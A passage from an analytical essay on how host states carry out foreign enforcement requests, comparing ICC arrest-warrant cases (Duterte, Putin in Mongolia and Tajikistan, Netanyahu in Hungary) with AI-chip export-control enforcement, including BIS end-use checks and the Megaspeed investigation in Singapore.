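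The government relied on a 2009 Philippine law on international crimes, which allows the authorities to surrender a suspect to an international court already dealing with the case. The request came through Interpol's Manila office, so it reached the police faster than it would have through diplomatic channels. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had fallen out with the Duterte family, and his officials had announced months earlier that they would honour a request from Interpol, so the police already had the government's backing.

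The solicitor general normally defends the government in court, but he declined to do so when Duterte's children challenged the arrest, because he had long argued that the ICC had no jurisdiction. The justice department took over the defence. A similar gap had halted the process in Italy, but it made little difference here because the law did not require the solicitor general's involvement and the president's office wanted the arrest.

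Under the ICC's founding treaty, a judge in the arresting state is supposed to check the suspect's identity, the arrest procedure and respect for his rights. Duterte was flown out so quickly, within a day, that he had no hearing before a Philippine court, and his supporters made that a central complaint. Without a hearing, no domestic judge could have stopped the transfer if the government had arrested the wrong man or a political enemy with no case against him.

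The same short chain of command did not produce a second quick arrest. In November 2025 the Philippine ombudsman announced that the ICC had issued a warrant for Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had been Duterte's police chief. The court did not confirm it at the time. Dela Rosa stopped attending the Senate, and officials said they were still settling the procedure for a surrender. Police had not arrested him by the end of 2025. The statute that had been enough in March was still in force, so a change in the law cannot explain the delay. A sitting senator with allies in the chamber is harder to arrest than a former president stepping off a plane, and the uproar over Duterte's departure had also given the government more reason to follow a proper procedure.

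### A ministry that courts data centres and licenses chips

For technology restrictions, the office in the middle of the chain is often a trade ministry, which may have its own reasons to hesitate. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) administers the Strategic Trade Act and the permit requirement for US-origin AI chips that Malaysia added in July 2025. It also oversees the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which attracts foreign companies, including data-centre operators. In late 2022, the ministry replaced "International" in its name with "Investment".

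Suppose a permit officer at MITI suspects that a new data centre is a front for re-exporting servers. If she asks for an inspection, any complaint from the investor goes to the minister who announced the project. This can weaken enforcement even if nobody bribes or threatens her. She may accept a written assurance instead of sending someone to inspect, or her superiors may assign the next vacant post to the investment side. Outsiders would see only that the permit office finds few problems.

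MITI's interest in investment may also help enforcement. The ministry knows the investors, can see which companies plan to buy which chips, and can attach conditions to the incentives it offers. It may also have a stronger motive to enforce than a ministry of justice would, because Malaysian data centres need American chips and Washington could cut the supply if too many went missing. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the minister, told the Financial Times that the US government wanted Malaysia to track shipments of Nvidia chips, and that he had set up a task force with the digital minister. The conflict of interest is therefore worst where the suspected diverter is a large investor and the requesting party's threat to cut off chips is not credible.

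Singapore separates export licensing from investment promotion. Singapore Customs, which issues permits under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, answers to the Ministry of Finance, while the Economic Development Board, which recruits investors, answers to the Ministry of Trade and Industry. A customs officer who blocks a shipment therefore does not have to explain the decision to the minister responsible for investment. This separation covers only individual decisions. The trade ministry still speaks for the government on export-control policy, and the government as a whole chose not to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The separation may also leave the officials who issue permits knowing less about what each company is building.

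The United States has the same conflict, since BIS belongs to a Commerce Department that also promotes exports and inward investment. To counter this, a 1995 executive order lets the departments of Defense, State and Energy review the licence applications that BIS receives and take disagreements to a committee and eventually to the president. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Malaysia could copy this without moving any officials, by giving the home ministry or the police a right to object to chip permits. Lawful exporters would wait longer, and whichever body got this right would have to employ people who understand the goods.

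### Changing the chain

The most radical fix is direct transmission, which sends the request straight to police, customs or a judge. It would have kept Njeem in custody, and the Rome appeal judges asked for roughly this power for cases where a minister fails to act. Italy's Constitutional Court refused, reasoning that whether judges acted would then depend on who received the papers first, without any coordination with the government. The 2012 law does let the prosecutor general bypass an inactive minister, but only for requests that Italy sends to the ICC.

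For chips, a narrower version seems better. Customs officers could receive foreign tip-offs directly and hold a shipment on their own authority for a few days, but only a court could confiscate it. Owners lose money when a tip is wrong or a foreign government is trying to hurt a competitor. At a capital cost of 10% a year, holding a US$100 million cargo costs about US$190,000 a week, before any penalty for late delivery. The host state would want the requesting party to cover that cost if the suspicion proves baseless.

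A deadline works only if the law also sets out what happens when it passes. The Italian judgment requires the minister to act "immediately" but gives no number of hours, which leaves the deadline open to dispute. A drafter could provide that a provisional hold continues until the minister lifts it in writing, so that inaction preserves the restriction. But a busy ministry might then leave innocent people's property in a warehouse, or refuse every request on the last day to be safe, so the hold needs a final limit after which a judge decides. That limit needs to be much shorter for a detained suspect than for goods.

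Deadlines must be shorter when the target can move. Njeem was gone two days after his arrest and al-Bashir two days after his arrival, and a container in a transhipment port may not stay much longer. A data centre with thousands of installed chips will usually still be there next month. For a fixed site, the host can use a slower procedure involving ministers and judges, which makes the agreement easier for a government worried about its sovereignty to accept.

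A minister who must give written reasons keeps the discretion to refuse, but has to use it visibly. In Italy the government's lawyers had objected that unconditional forwarding would turn the minister into a sorting clerk. The constitutional court accepted that exceptional refusals may be necessary, but required the minister to state them at once so that judges can review them. Had that rule applied in January 2025, Nordio would have had to choose one explanation while Njeem was still in Turin. However, honest reasons may reveal intelligence or insult the other government, and a minister can avoid giving them by using vague wording. The duty to give reasons also has little effect on governments that don't mind refusing openly, such as those of Mongolia, Hungary and Tajikistan, whose cases appear in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025).

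A host can also name one officer, with a deputy for weekends, who must see each request through and report on it to the requesting party. That would have made it harder for Italy's justice ministry to say that the release and the return were outside its competence. The officer needs authority over police or customs. The ICC's member governments have focal points on non-cooperation, but these are country representatives in New York who can share news of a suspect's travel and cannot send police. The named officer risks being blamed for a decision taken above her, as Italy's treatment of ministers and staff suggests. She would need protection against dismissal and a rule that any instruction to stand down must reach her in writing.

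The parties can test all of this with little effort before they need it. Italy handled its first ICC arrest over a weekend, using a procedure that had existed for twelve years. A requesting party could ask the host to run a rehearsal before the agreement takes effect. They would send a mock request on a Saturday, then record which office had it on Monday and who had the authority to stop a plane.

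## Judging whether the government wants to comply

A weekend rehearsal can show that an office has no duty officer, but not how ministers will respond to a real request that conflicts with their interests. Since the 1990s, scholars have disagreed about how often states break agreements because they are unable to keep them rather than unwilling. A requesting party has to judge which reason applies before it decides whether to pay for training or threaten a penalty.

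### Two accounts of non-compliance

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial account in *On Compliance* (1993). They expect states to keep most of their agreements, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials get used to following the rules, and most governments accept that treaties are binding. In their view, deliberate defiance is rare. States more often fail to comply because the text is unclear and two governments read it differently in good faith, because a state lacks the money and staff to do what it promised, or because the necessary changes take longer than the treaty allows. Punishment does little to solve these problems. Chayes and Chayes recommend regular reporting, a way of settling disputes over what the rules mean, and technical and financial help.

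George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied with the enforcement account in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states comply with most treaties and rarely punish each other, but thought this might only show that the treaties required little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A party can usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring it takes a larger penalty. Governments that can't arrange such penalties tend to sign shallow treaties and then comply with them.

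If states agree that no data centre may run a training job above a certain amount of compute without an inspection, a host with no large data centre will comply for years without giving anything up. Its record becomes evidence of whether it wants to comply only when an investor offers to build one there on condition that inspectors stay away.

If Chayes and Chayes are right, violations of such an agreement should be concentrated in host states with few inspectors and should often involve vague terms, such as what counts as a single training job. They should become rarer as the parties clarify the rules and pay for inspectors. If Downs and colleagues are right, well-run states will also violate the agreement, even where the text is clear, and violations will increase with the value of the computing power at stake.

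### Three governments that refused an arrest

Open refusals to carry out ICC arrest warrants are a useful test of the two accounts, because the duty is specific and the suspect's location is publicly known.

Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia on 2 September 2024, almost eighteen months after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him. It argued that customary international law gave a sitting head of state immunity, that Russia had not waived it, and that, unlike in earlier cases, no Security Council resolution required cooperation. Weatherall's *Introductory Note to Finding Under Art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute* analyses the judges' October 2024 decision. They held that Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes such immunity even for leaders of non-member states, and that Mongolia's duty to the court overrode any duty to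 Russia. They referred Mongolia to the Assembly of States Parties, noting that it had not said it would cooperate next time.

That December, the Assembly of States Parties took note of the finding and urged members to consult the court effectively. Mongolia tried to appeal and to have judges disqualified, but had failed at both by March 2025, according to the Assembly. *Tajikistan lets Putin enter despite ICC arrest warrant*, a news summary, reports that Mongolia's government also gave a more practical reason for not detaining Putin, its dependence on Russian energy. The summary gives the wrong year for the visit, but the motive is plausible.

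Hungary hosted Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, from 3 to 6 April 2025. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him in November 2024 over alleged war crimes in Gaza, and on 21 March it had asked Hungary to arrest him. According to Johari's *Cooperation Without Consequence* (2026), Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had personally assured Netanyahu that he would be safe.

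Daily News Hungary's *Hungary breached obligations by failing to arrest Israel’s Netanyahu during April visit* reports the government's reasons for not making the arrest. The government said that it had not passed the law its police would need, that Netanyahu had immunity, and that the warrant was not an impartial legal act. The judges replied that a member of the court cannot use gaps in its own law as an excuse, that immunity did not apply, and that a member cannot choose which of the court's decisions to obey.

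The judges referred Hungary to the Assembly in July 2025. In September its ambassador told the Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, that the warrant was a political tool. The Bureau took note of his statement and deferred the subject to the Assembly's December session, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Agenda and decisions* (2025). By then Hungary had given notice that it would leave the court in June 2026.

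Tajikistan, a member of the International Criminal Court, did not arrest Putin when he visited from 8 to 10 October 2025. It cited his immunity and a 2008 agreement among former Soviet states, under which it had promised visiting heads of state security and free movement. ZMINA's *International Criminal Court declares Tajikistan’s failure to execute arrest warrant for Putin* (2026) reports that the judges noted Tajikistan had ratified the court's treaty eight years before signing the 2008 agreement, and that a member must carry out the court's requests even if it has promised other states to uphold immunities. The 2008 agreement also appeared to preserve its parties' obligations under other treaties. Tajikistan cited a second agreement but did not supply a copy. The judges referred Tajikistan to the court's Assembly of States Parties in March 2026, and the Assembly's executive committee invited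 a Tajik representative to its meeting on 6 May.

### What capacity does and does not explain

A lack of capacity explains little in these three cases. The hosts knew where their guests would be and had police around them. The Assembly's president wrote to the Hungarian and Tajik foreign ministers shortly before the visits, so neither government could plausibly have forgotten the warrant. Arresting a leader who travels with armed bodyguards is harder than routine police work, but the arguments the judges addressed were about the law and, in Hungary's case, the court's fairness.

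Unclear rules explain somewhat more. Just Security quotes a scholar who called the court's main reasoning on immunity, from a 2019 judgment, "slightly fuzzy". Weatherall, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that Article 27 does not by itself settle the conflict between a host's duties to the court and to the visitor's state. Mongolia's lawyers therefore had a respectable argument, but the judges had already rejected it in July 2023, in a reply to another member state that they sent to all the others. If confusion had been the cause, one would expect Mongolia to have promised to comply once it had a clear answer.

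These states also did not need more time. Tajikistan had ratified the Rome Statute 25 years before Putin's visit, and Hungary had belonged to the International Criminal Court since 2002.

Hungary is the closest case to an experiment, because its government changed while its police and treaty duties stayed the same. Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026. Before he took office, he promised that Hungary would stay in the International Criminal Court and execute its warrants, including the one for Netanyahu, according to Newsit's *Η Ουγγαρία παραμένει μέλος του Διεθνούς Ποινικού Δικαστηρίου* (2026). On 27 May, days after Magyar submitted the bill, parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay, and Hungary cancelled its withdrawal just before it was due to take effect on 2 June. A government that wanted an arrest law could presumably have passed one about as quickly.

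There is less evidence that the government would keep its promise to arrest Netanyahu. Magyar had also invited him to Budapest for the anniversary of the 1956 uprising on 23 October, and explained that he had invited every leader he had spoken to by telephone. Two days before the anniversary, Euronews' *Az izraeli elnök magyarországi látogatása új helyzet Netanjahu számára is* (2026) covered a visit to Hungary by Israel's president. The court has announced no warrant for the president, so his visit did not test the promise as a visit by Netanyahu would.

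Staying in the court was much easier for Hungary than arresting the head of a friendly government, and it brought some benefits. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Road Back to the Rule of Law Runs Through the ICC* (2026) points out that the EU requires candidate countries to join the court and has made binding commitments to protect it. Hungarian lawyers had also warned that leaving would damage the country's standing.

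In Albania, the obstacle to compliance was capacity. Some years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Albania found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, that its former communist government had left in bunkers, and it declared the stock in 2003. It lacked the money and equipment to destroy the agent safely, so it accepted help, and the United States paid for most of the work. After technical problems, Albania missed the April 2007 deadline by about ten weeks, but it was still the first declared possessor to destroy its whole stock.

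The managerial remedy of helping a state to comply worked in Albania, where threats would not have got an incinerator built any sooner. Destroying the mustard agent was expensive but not politically difficult, because Albanian ministers had little reason to keep it. A host government may have much more reason to keep a data centre full of AI chips.

Three refusals can't show how common defiance is. Chayes and Chayes could call them exceptions, since most of the court's roughly 125 members have never hosted a president wanted by the court. However, Downs and colleagues could reply that compliance has never required those members to give up anything. On balance, the enforcement account seems the better guide when a capable host would have to sacrifice other interests to comply, and the managerial account when compliance mainly requires money or skill.

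### Consultations under Article 97

A host that can't carry out a request has good reason to admit it early. Article 97 of the ICC's treaty provides a procedure for this, requiring members to consult the court without delay about problems that may impede a request. The article's examples, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, include too little information, a suspect nobody can find, and a conflict with an existing treaty obligation to another state.

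Timing helps distinguish a real difficulty from an excuse. Mongolia asked for consultations three days before Putin arrived, almost sixteen months after it received the request for his arrest. The judges concluded that Mongolia did not appear to be seeking a solution. Hungary never asked for consultations. By contrast, South Africa consulted the court before its 2023 summit and afterwards applied for a domestic warrant for Putin, as Weatherall recounts.

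In June 2026, judges at the International Criminal Court ruled on a request from a member state that was considering hosting peace talks that Putin might attend. They kept the state's name secret. *Did the International Criminal Court Just Ease Restrictions on Putin?* (The Moscow Times, 2026) assumes that it was Switzerland, which had emerged as a possible host in August 2025.

Maia (2026), in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?*, explains that the judges refused to treat Article 97 as a way to get general legal advice or advance permission. To consult the court under it, a member state must have a concrete difficulty with a specific request and provide all the relevant information. The state's duty to arrest continues during the consultations, and under the court's treaty only the Security Council can suspend it.

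The judges left themselves room to consider a host's obligations under the UN Charter when they later decide whether it broke the court's treaty. This applies only if the United Nations formally convenes a peace conference on a member's territory and the suspect attends as head of state or government. Talks with any other sponsor will not, in principle, create a competing obligation. Maia stresses that this is no exception to the duty to arrest, and the host still can't know in advance how the judges will rule. Even so, a government that wants to receive Putin now has a reason to seek UN sponsorship for the meeting.

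An agreement on AI chips could use a similar procedure. A host that could not carry out an inspection would have to name the obstacle and provide evidence of it within a fixed number of days after receiving the request. The chips would stay where they were in the meantime, and a body other than the host would decide whether the obstacle was a valid excuse. A host that first raised a difficulty on the morning of the inspection would have to explain why it had not done so earlier.

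### The host's choice as an inequality

A host that is able to enforce a restriction will do so when

*p* × *F* + *B* > *D* + *X*

Here *p* is the probability that inaction brings a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *B* is the benefit of acting, such as better relations with the requesting party. *D* and *X* are the domestic and diplomatic disadvantages of acting.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a host suspects a large data-centre investor of passing restricted chips to a forbidden customer. The host expects to lose US$500 million in chip supplies if the requesting party punishes it for inaction, but puts the chance of punishment at 20%, so the expected penalty is US$100 million. Acting would avoid that penalty and bring US$30 million in goodwill, a total benefit of US$130 million. It would also cost US$150 million at home, mostly in lost investment but including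 US$5 million for inspectors and lawyers, and another US$60 million in retaliation from the customer's government. The host does nothing because the total cost of acting, US$210 million, exceeds the benefit.

Help with capacity barely changes this result. If the requesting party pays for the inspectors and lawyers, the cost falls only to US$205 million. If it raises the probability of a penalty from 20% to 40%, the left side becomes US$230 million and the host enforces even without the help. At the original 20%, the penalty would have to exceed US$900 million to have the same effect.

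In 2025, Hungary faced a near-certain adverse finding that carried almost no penalty. Johari argues that other members see this and reconsider how much they gain from cooperating. The Assembly held its first debate on non-cooperation that December, and Justice Info's *After the ICC Assembly, the elephants remain in the room* found that the debate brought no progress. Helping the court may meanwhile have become riskier diplomatically. Johari reports that the United States sanctioned two of the court's judges within days of their vote to uphold the Gaza investigation. A government considering whether to arrest Netanyahu could reasonably wonder what the United States would do to it.

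The inequality is of limited use for forecasting. Governments don't record the losses involved, and someone who estimates them after seeing what a host did can make the numbers fit any outcome. The person deciding may also face different losses from the country. A minister who enforces may lose a donor this year, while the penalty for inaction falls on a successor. An analyst should therefore write down the estimates before the request goes out, with separate figures for the minister and the state where their interests differ.

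### Signs that separate unwillingness from incapacity

Outsiders can't observe political will directly, but they can compare what a host does in politically easy cases with what it does in politically difficult ones. El-Hishri, whom Germany surrendered, was the first person suspected of crimes in Libya to come before the court, according to PGA's *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025). Germany plainly has the police and the law to arrest Netanyahu too, yet LFJL, a human rights group that works on Libya, told the Assembly that Germany, France and Poland had all publicly expressed doubt that they would be ready to do so.

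With technology restrictions, comparing how a government handles politically sensitive cases with how it handles others can mislead, because the sensitive cases are often harder in other ways too. A large data-centre operator has better lawyers and a more complicated ownership structure than a trader with one warehouse, so an honest but overstretched agency might catch only the trader. The fairest comparison is between suspects of similar size and complexity who differ in their political connections.

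Requests for help usually suggest that a government wants to enforce the restrictions, especially when they are specific. A customs service that asks for a tool to identify chip models and for training for twelve named officers has probably thought about using them. But a government can also ask for help to gain time or get free equipment, and a proud or secretive one may deny that it needs any, as Malaysia did in 2004. How a government used earlier help is better evidence. If the officers trained last year now work in another department, more training is unlikely to solve the problem.

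A budget shows a government's priorities when compared with spending on similar work in the same country. A host that employs hundreds of people to catch cigarette smugglers and two to check strategic goods has chosen to give strategic goods a low priority, though the comparison is a little unfair because tobacco duty brings in revenue and chip controls do not. If the whole customs service lacks computers, the country may simply be poor. Published budgets can also overstate the effort, because a ministry may announce fifty inspector jobs and leave most of them unfilled. Outsiders should ask how many inspectors are employed and how many visits they made last year.

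Prosecuting a well-connected firm is stronger evidence of political will, because it harms the government's own interests. But a government that doesn't prosecute isn't necessarily protecting the firm, since the managers of a well-connected firm, such as the Malaysian centrifuge factory, may not have known about the violation. A government may also prosecute to hurt a rival rather than out of commitment to the restriction, much as the Philippine president's quarrel with the Duterte family made one arrest easier. It helps to check whether firms close to the current leadership ever face charges.

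A host government's promise to the target not to enforce is the clearest warning sign, because the government makes it before any practical obstacle has arisen. Orbán's promise to Netanyahu made Hungary's later argument that it lacked the necessary law hard to take seriously. For data centres, the equivalent might be an investment contract that promises no unannounced inspections, or a free-trade zone that customs officers may enter only with the operator's consent.

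Even assurances need careful reading. A minister may promise something that the courts will not allow, and an investment contract may contain a standard confidentiality clause that nobody meant as protection for smugglers. A government may also give assurances privately, so the lack of a public one doesn't show that none was given. An invitation is weaker evidence than an assurance. Magyar, for example, combined his with a promise to carry out the warrant.

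When the signs conflict, the requesting party can test the host by offering to pay for the work. In the invented example, that would cost US$5 million, far less than a dispute over penalties. The offer should cover a specific task, such as inspecting one named site by a certain date, and provide the people and equipment that the host claims to lack. If the host then carries out the inspection, it probably had a capacity problem. If the host finds a new obstacle each time the requesting party removes one, it probably doesn't want the inspection. The test takes time, and a smuggler could use those weeks to move the chips, so the requesting party should first get the host to agree to freeze the site. The host's answer to that request is also useful evidence, because a freeze takes far less skill than an inspection.

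## Inspecting and gathering evidence on another state's territory

Freezing a site keeps the evidence in place, but someone still has to enter it, compare the goods with the exporter's declaration, and collect evidence that a court will accept. Officials of the requesting party can inspect only what the host allows. The host's own police may lack access to the records they need to prove their case, which are often in the requesting party's country.

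### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that an exported item is in the place the exporter declared and is being used as declared. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out two kinds. In a pre-licence check, officials visit the buyer before BIS decides whether to allow the export. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after delivery and look for the goods.

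BIS analysts use licence applications, shipping records and tips to choose which buyers to visit. A company that opened last year and has ordered more servers than its building could power is an obvious candidate, as is a buyer that shares an address with a company already under US restrictions.

The officers, who work from US embassies, then need permission, which either the company or the host government can refuse. Some governments ask only for notice, while others send their own officials along. In China, the commerce ministry arranges and attends the visits under a 2004 understanding with the United States.

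At the site, the officers confirm that the company exists, ask who ordered the goods and why, read the delivery papers and ask to see the goods. For AI servers, they can compare serial numbers in the racks with the manufacturer's records, and a random sample is enough. If 5% of a large stock is missing, checking 59 randomly chosen serial numbers gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. The officers have to choose the sample themselves, because a company that chooses which rack to open will choose a full one. They should also open some of the server cases, because a label is easy to copy onto an empty case.

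If the finding is favourable, BIS usually closes the check. If it isn't, BIS can refuse future licences, refer the case to prosecutors, or put the company on one of two public lists. The Unverified List names companies that BIS could not confirm as genuine recipients of US goods. The Entity List is harsher. Exporters need a licence to send specified items to the foreign parties on it, and BIS usually refuses. These measures don't recover the servers, which only the host state's authorities can seize.

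Even a favourable inspection shows little more than where the servers were that day. They could be moved the following week. A prohibited customer could also use them remotely, and an officer checking serial numbers could not detect this.

BIS reported more than 1,500 end-use checks for 2023, its highest annual total up to then. It used about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, along with embassy commercial staff and agents sent from the United States. One officer, based in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS handles roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, and many more exports need no licence, so it never checks the great majority of shipments. With so few officers, choosing whom to visit matters more than making each visit thorough.

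### When the host government blocks the visit

A host state that doesn't want an inspection rarely has to refuse it, because it can keep postponing it. According to US officials, by the autumn of 2022 China's commerce ministry had not allowed any BIS checks for about two years.

Matthew Axelrod, then the head of BIS's enforcement arm, issued a policy on 7 October 2022 that set a penalty for such delays. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS starts the process of adding the unchecked company to the Unverified List. Once the company is listed, exporters cannot use licence exceptions to ship to it and must get a signed statement from it before shipping even goods that need no licence. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

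BIS put 31 Chinese companies and institutions on the Unverified List the same day. China's commerce ministry then began scheduling visits, and in December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese parties from the list after completing its checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023, shortly before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. The policy had no such effect in Russia. BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List in December 2022 because their government kept preventing checks.

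The pandemic had given China a plausible reason for the earlier delays, but most of its pandemic restrictions were still in force when the visits resumed, so the threat of listing more likely explains why they resumed. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the policy made a penalty for inaction almost certain and placed it on companies that could complain to their own ministers. Russian companies had less to lose because the United States had already cut off most of their supplies after the invasion of Ukraine.

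One objection to the policy is that it penalizes a company for what its government did. BIS can answer that a place on the Unverified List records a failure to verify and is not an accusation. That answer is weaker for the Entity List, where a company may lose its American suppliers even though no one has found anything wrong with it. A requesting party might still accept this, since otherwise any government could shield any company by ignoring requests for checks.

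The deadlines apply only when a check does not take place. A host can admit the officers but accompany them everywhere and make sure they see very little. The policy also sets no deadline for BIS to act if it still has suspicions after a check.

### Two investigations of Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud-computing company, began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025, it had imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Some reports give a total of about US$13 billion, a figure from internal records that Reuters reviewed. IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'* explains that this total includes overlapping commitments and purchases that may never have gone through.

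US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls.

Both governments published accounts of their investigations in November 2026, after the case drew attention because of reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. The American entries below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), as reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and from the later Entity List notice. The Singaporean entries come from a 12 November statement by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

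| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an inquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | United States |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs start investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | United States |
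| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | United States |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS carries out an end-use check at Megaspeed; Singapore's police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport | Both for the check, Singapore for the exact date, police interview and passport |
| After the check | The US Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | United States |
| 7 July 2025 | Singapore asks US authorities to help it get cooperation from Super Micro, an American server supplier | Singapore |
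| From September 2025 | Singapore repeats the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI | Singapore |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang and return her passport on the 26th | Singapore |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | United States |

The two governments describe the visit of 24 June differently. The United States says its agents carried out the check together with Singaporean law enforcement officials. Singapore says it was a voluntary check by BIS, on the same day as a police interview for Singapore's own inquiry, and that this was how it first learned of any American interest in Megaspeed. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for four months, and Washington had started the year before.

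Alice Huang did not live in Singapore. She had flown in for the interview with BIS, according to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help*, and the police took her passport so that she could not leave.

The Singapore authorities then had to prove an offence under Singapore law, in this case a false declaration about the servers' buyer or destination. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

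Answering that question requires evidence of what the buyer told the supplier, which is in the supplier's records, and of where the servers ended up, which port and data-centre records in other countries might show. One of CBS News' sources said it would help to know what Super Micro had declared about its exports, including whether it had registered the goods as bound for Malaysia. Singapore's ministry says that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation and that the US government, despite repeated requests, provided "limited information or assistance" about the company.

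The police kept Alice Huang's passport for 247 days. They concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, and she left the day she got her passport back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

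### What each government says went wrong

Most of the American criticism, like Singapore's complaint, is directed at Washington. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said that the Commerce Department still had to explain why listing Megaspeed had taken so long. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly before the listing that Commerce had not yet acted. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote in a letter that the department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

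House Democrats suspect that Nvidia, the company selling the chips, had too much influence over the US investigation into Megaspeed. On 19 November they asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about Nvidia's part in it (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). They requested records by 1 December showing whether anyone had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

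Unnamed insiders made a broader accusation in early December. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, one said superiors had cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after meetings with Nvidia executives. Others said investigators had passed cases to the FBI because they could not make progress inside Commerce. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false".

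The same events may have a more ordinary explanation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, also based on unnamed officials, that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often ask for this because two agencies questioning the same witnesses can damage a criminal case. No published documents settle which account is right, and both could be partly true.

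The US government has not explained why it gave Singapore so little. When The Straits Times asked, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply (*Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). The Justice Department pointed to its criminal case against Super Micro's co-founder and two others, which it had announced on 19 March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The co-founder denies the charges, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

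That announcement came three weeks after Alice Huang left Singapore. So American prosecutors were probably preparing a case about servers from the same supplier while Singapore's police were asking for Super Micro's records. US law keeps much of what a grand jury hears secret, and prosecutors don't like to alert suspects before an indictment. Those would be understandable reasons to withhold the records, but withholding them would have deprived Singapore of its best chance to detain the one suspect within its reach.

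A requesting party can cause the failure it later complains about. Singapore's police were already investigating, the suspect was in the country, and Singapore had the legal power to keep her there. But Singapore says it lacked evidence held in the United States, which training, threats or a new statute in Singapore would not have supplied.

Singapore's account deserves some scepticism. The ministry had a reason to direct attention elsewhere, because it published the account when American politicians were asking why Megaspeed had got so far. The police might also have obtained more by serving an order on Super Micro's office in Singapore, though that order may not have reached records that the parent company keeps in California. And the missing records might have shown that the declarations were true.

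The Entity List notice cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice does not say any diversion took place. A committee of US departments can list a company on that basis without proving anything to a judge. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which disputes the allegation and says it will challenge the listing.

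BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after the company let it visit. Under the 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check on a company, the process of adding that company to the Entity List can start after little more than four months. There may be good reasons to wait after a completed check, such as protecting a criminal investigation. But a company with something to hide could conclude that agreeing to a visit would delay a listing longer than refusing one.

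The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government would keep investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). He said police had released Alice Huang because there was no basis for further prosecution. The American criminal investigation was also still open on 1 December, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, and according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), it did not name the rules the company might have broken or the items involved.

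The next day, two senators asked Nvidia to explain by 14 December what it had sold to Megaspeed and where it had shipped the chips it billed to customers in Singapore. IBTimes UK reports that such customers accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Singapore's police can therefore see the companies and invoices in such a case, but most of the hardware is outside Singapore.

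### Malaysia waits for a formal request

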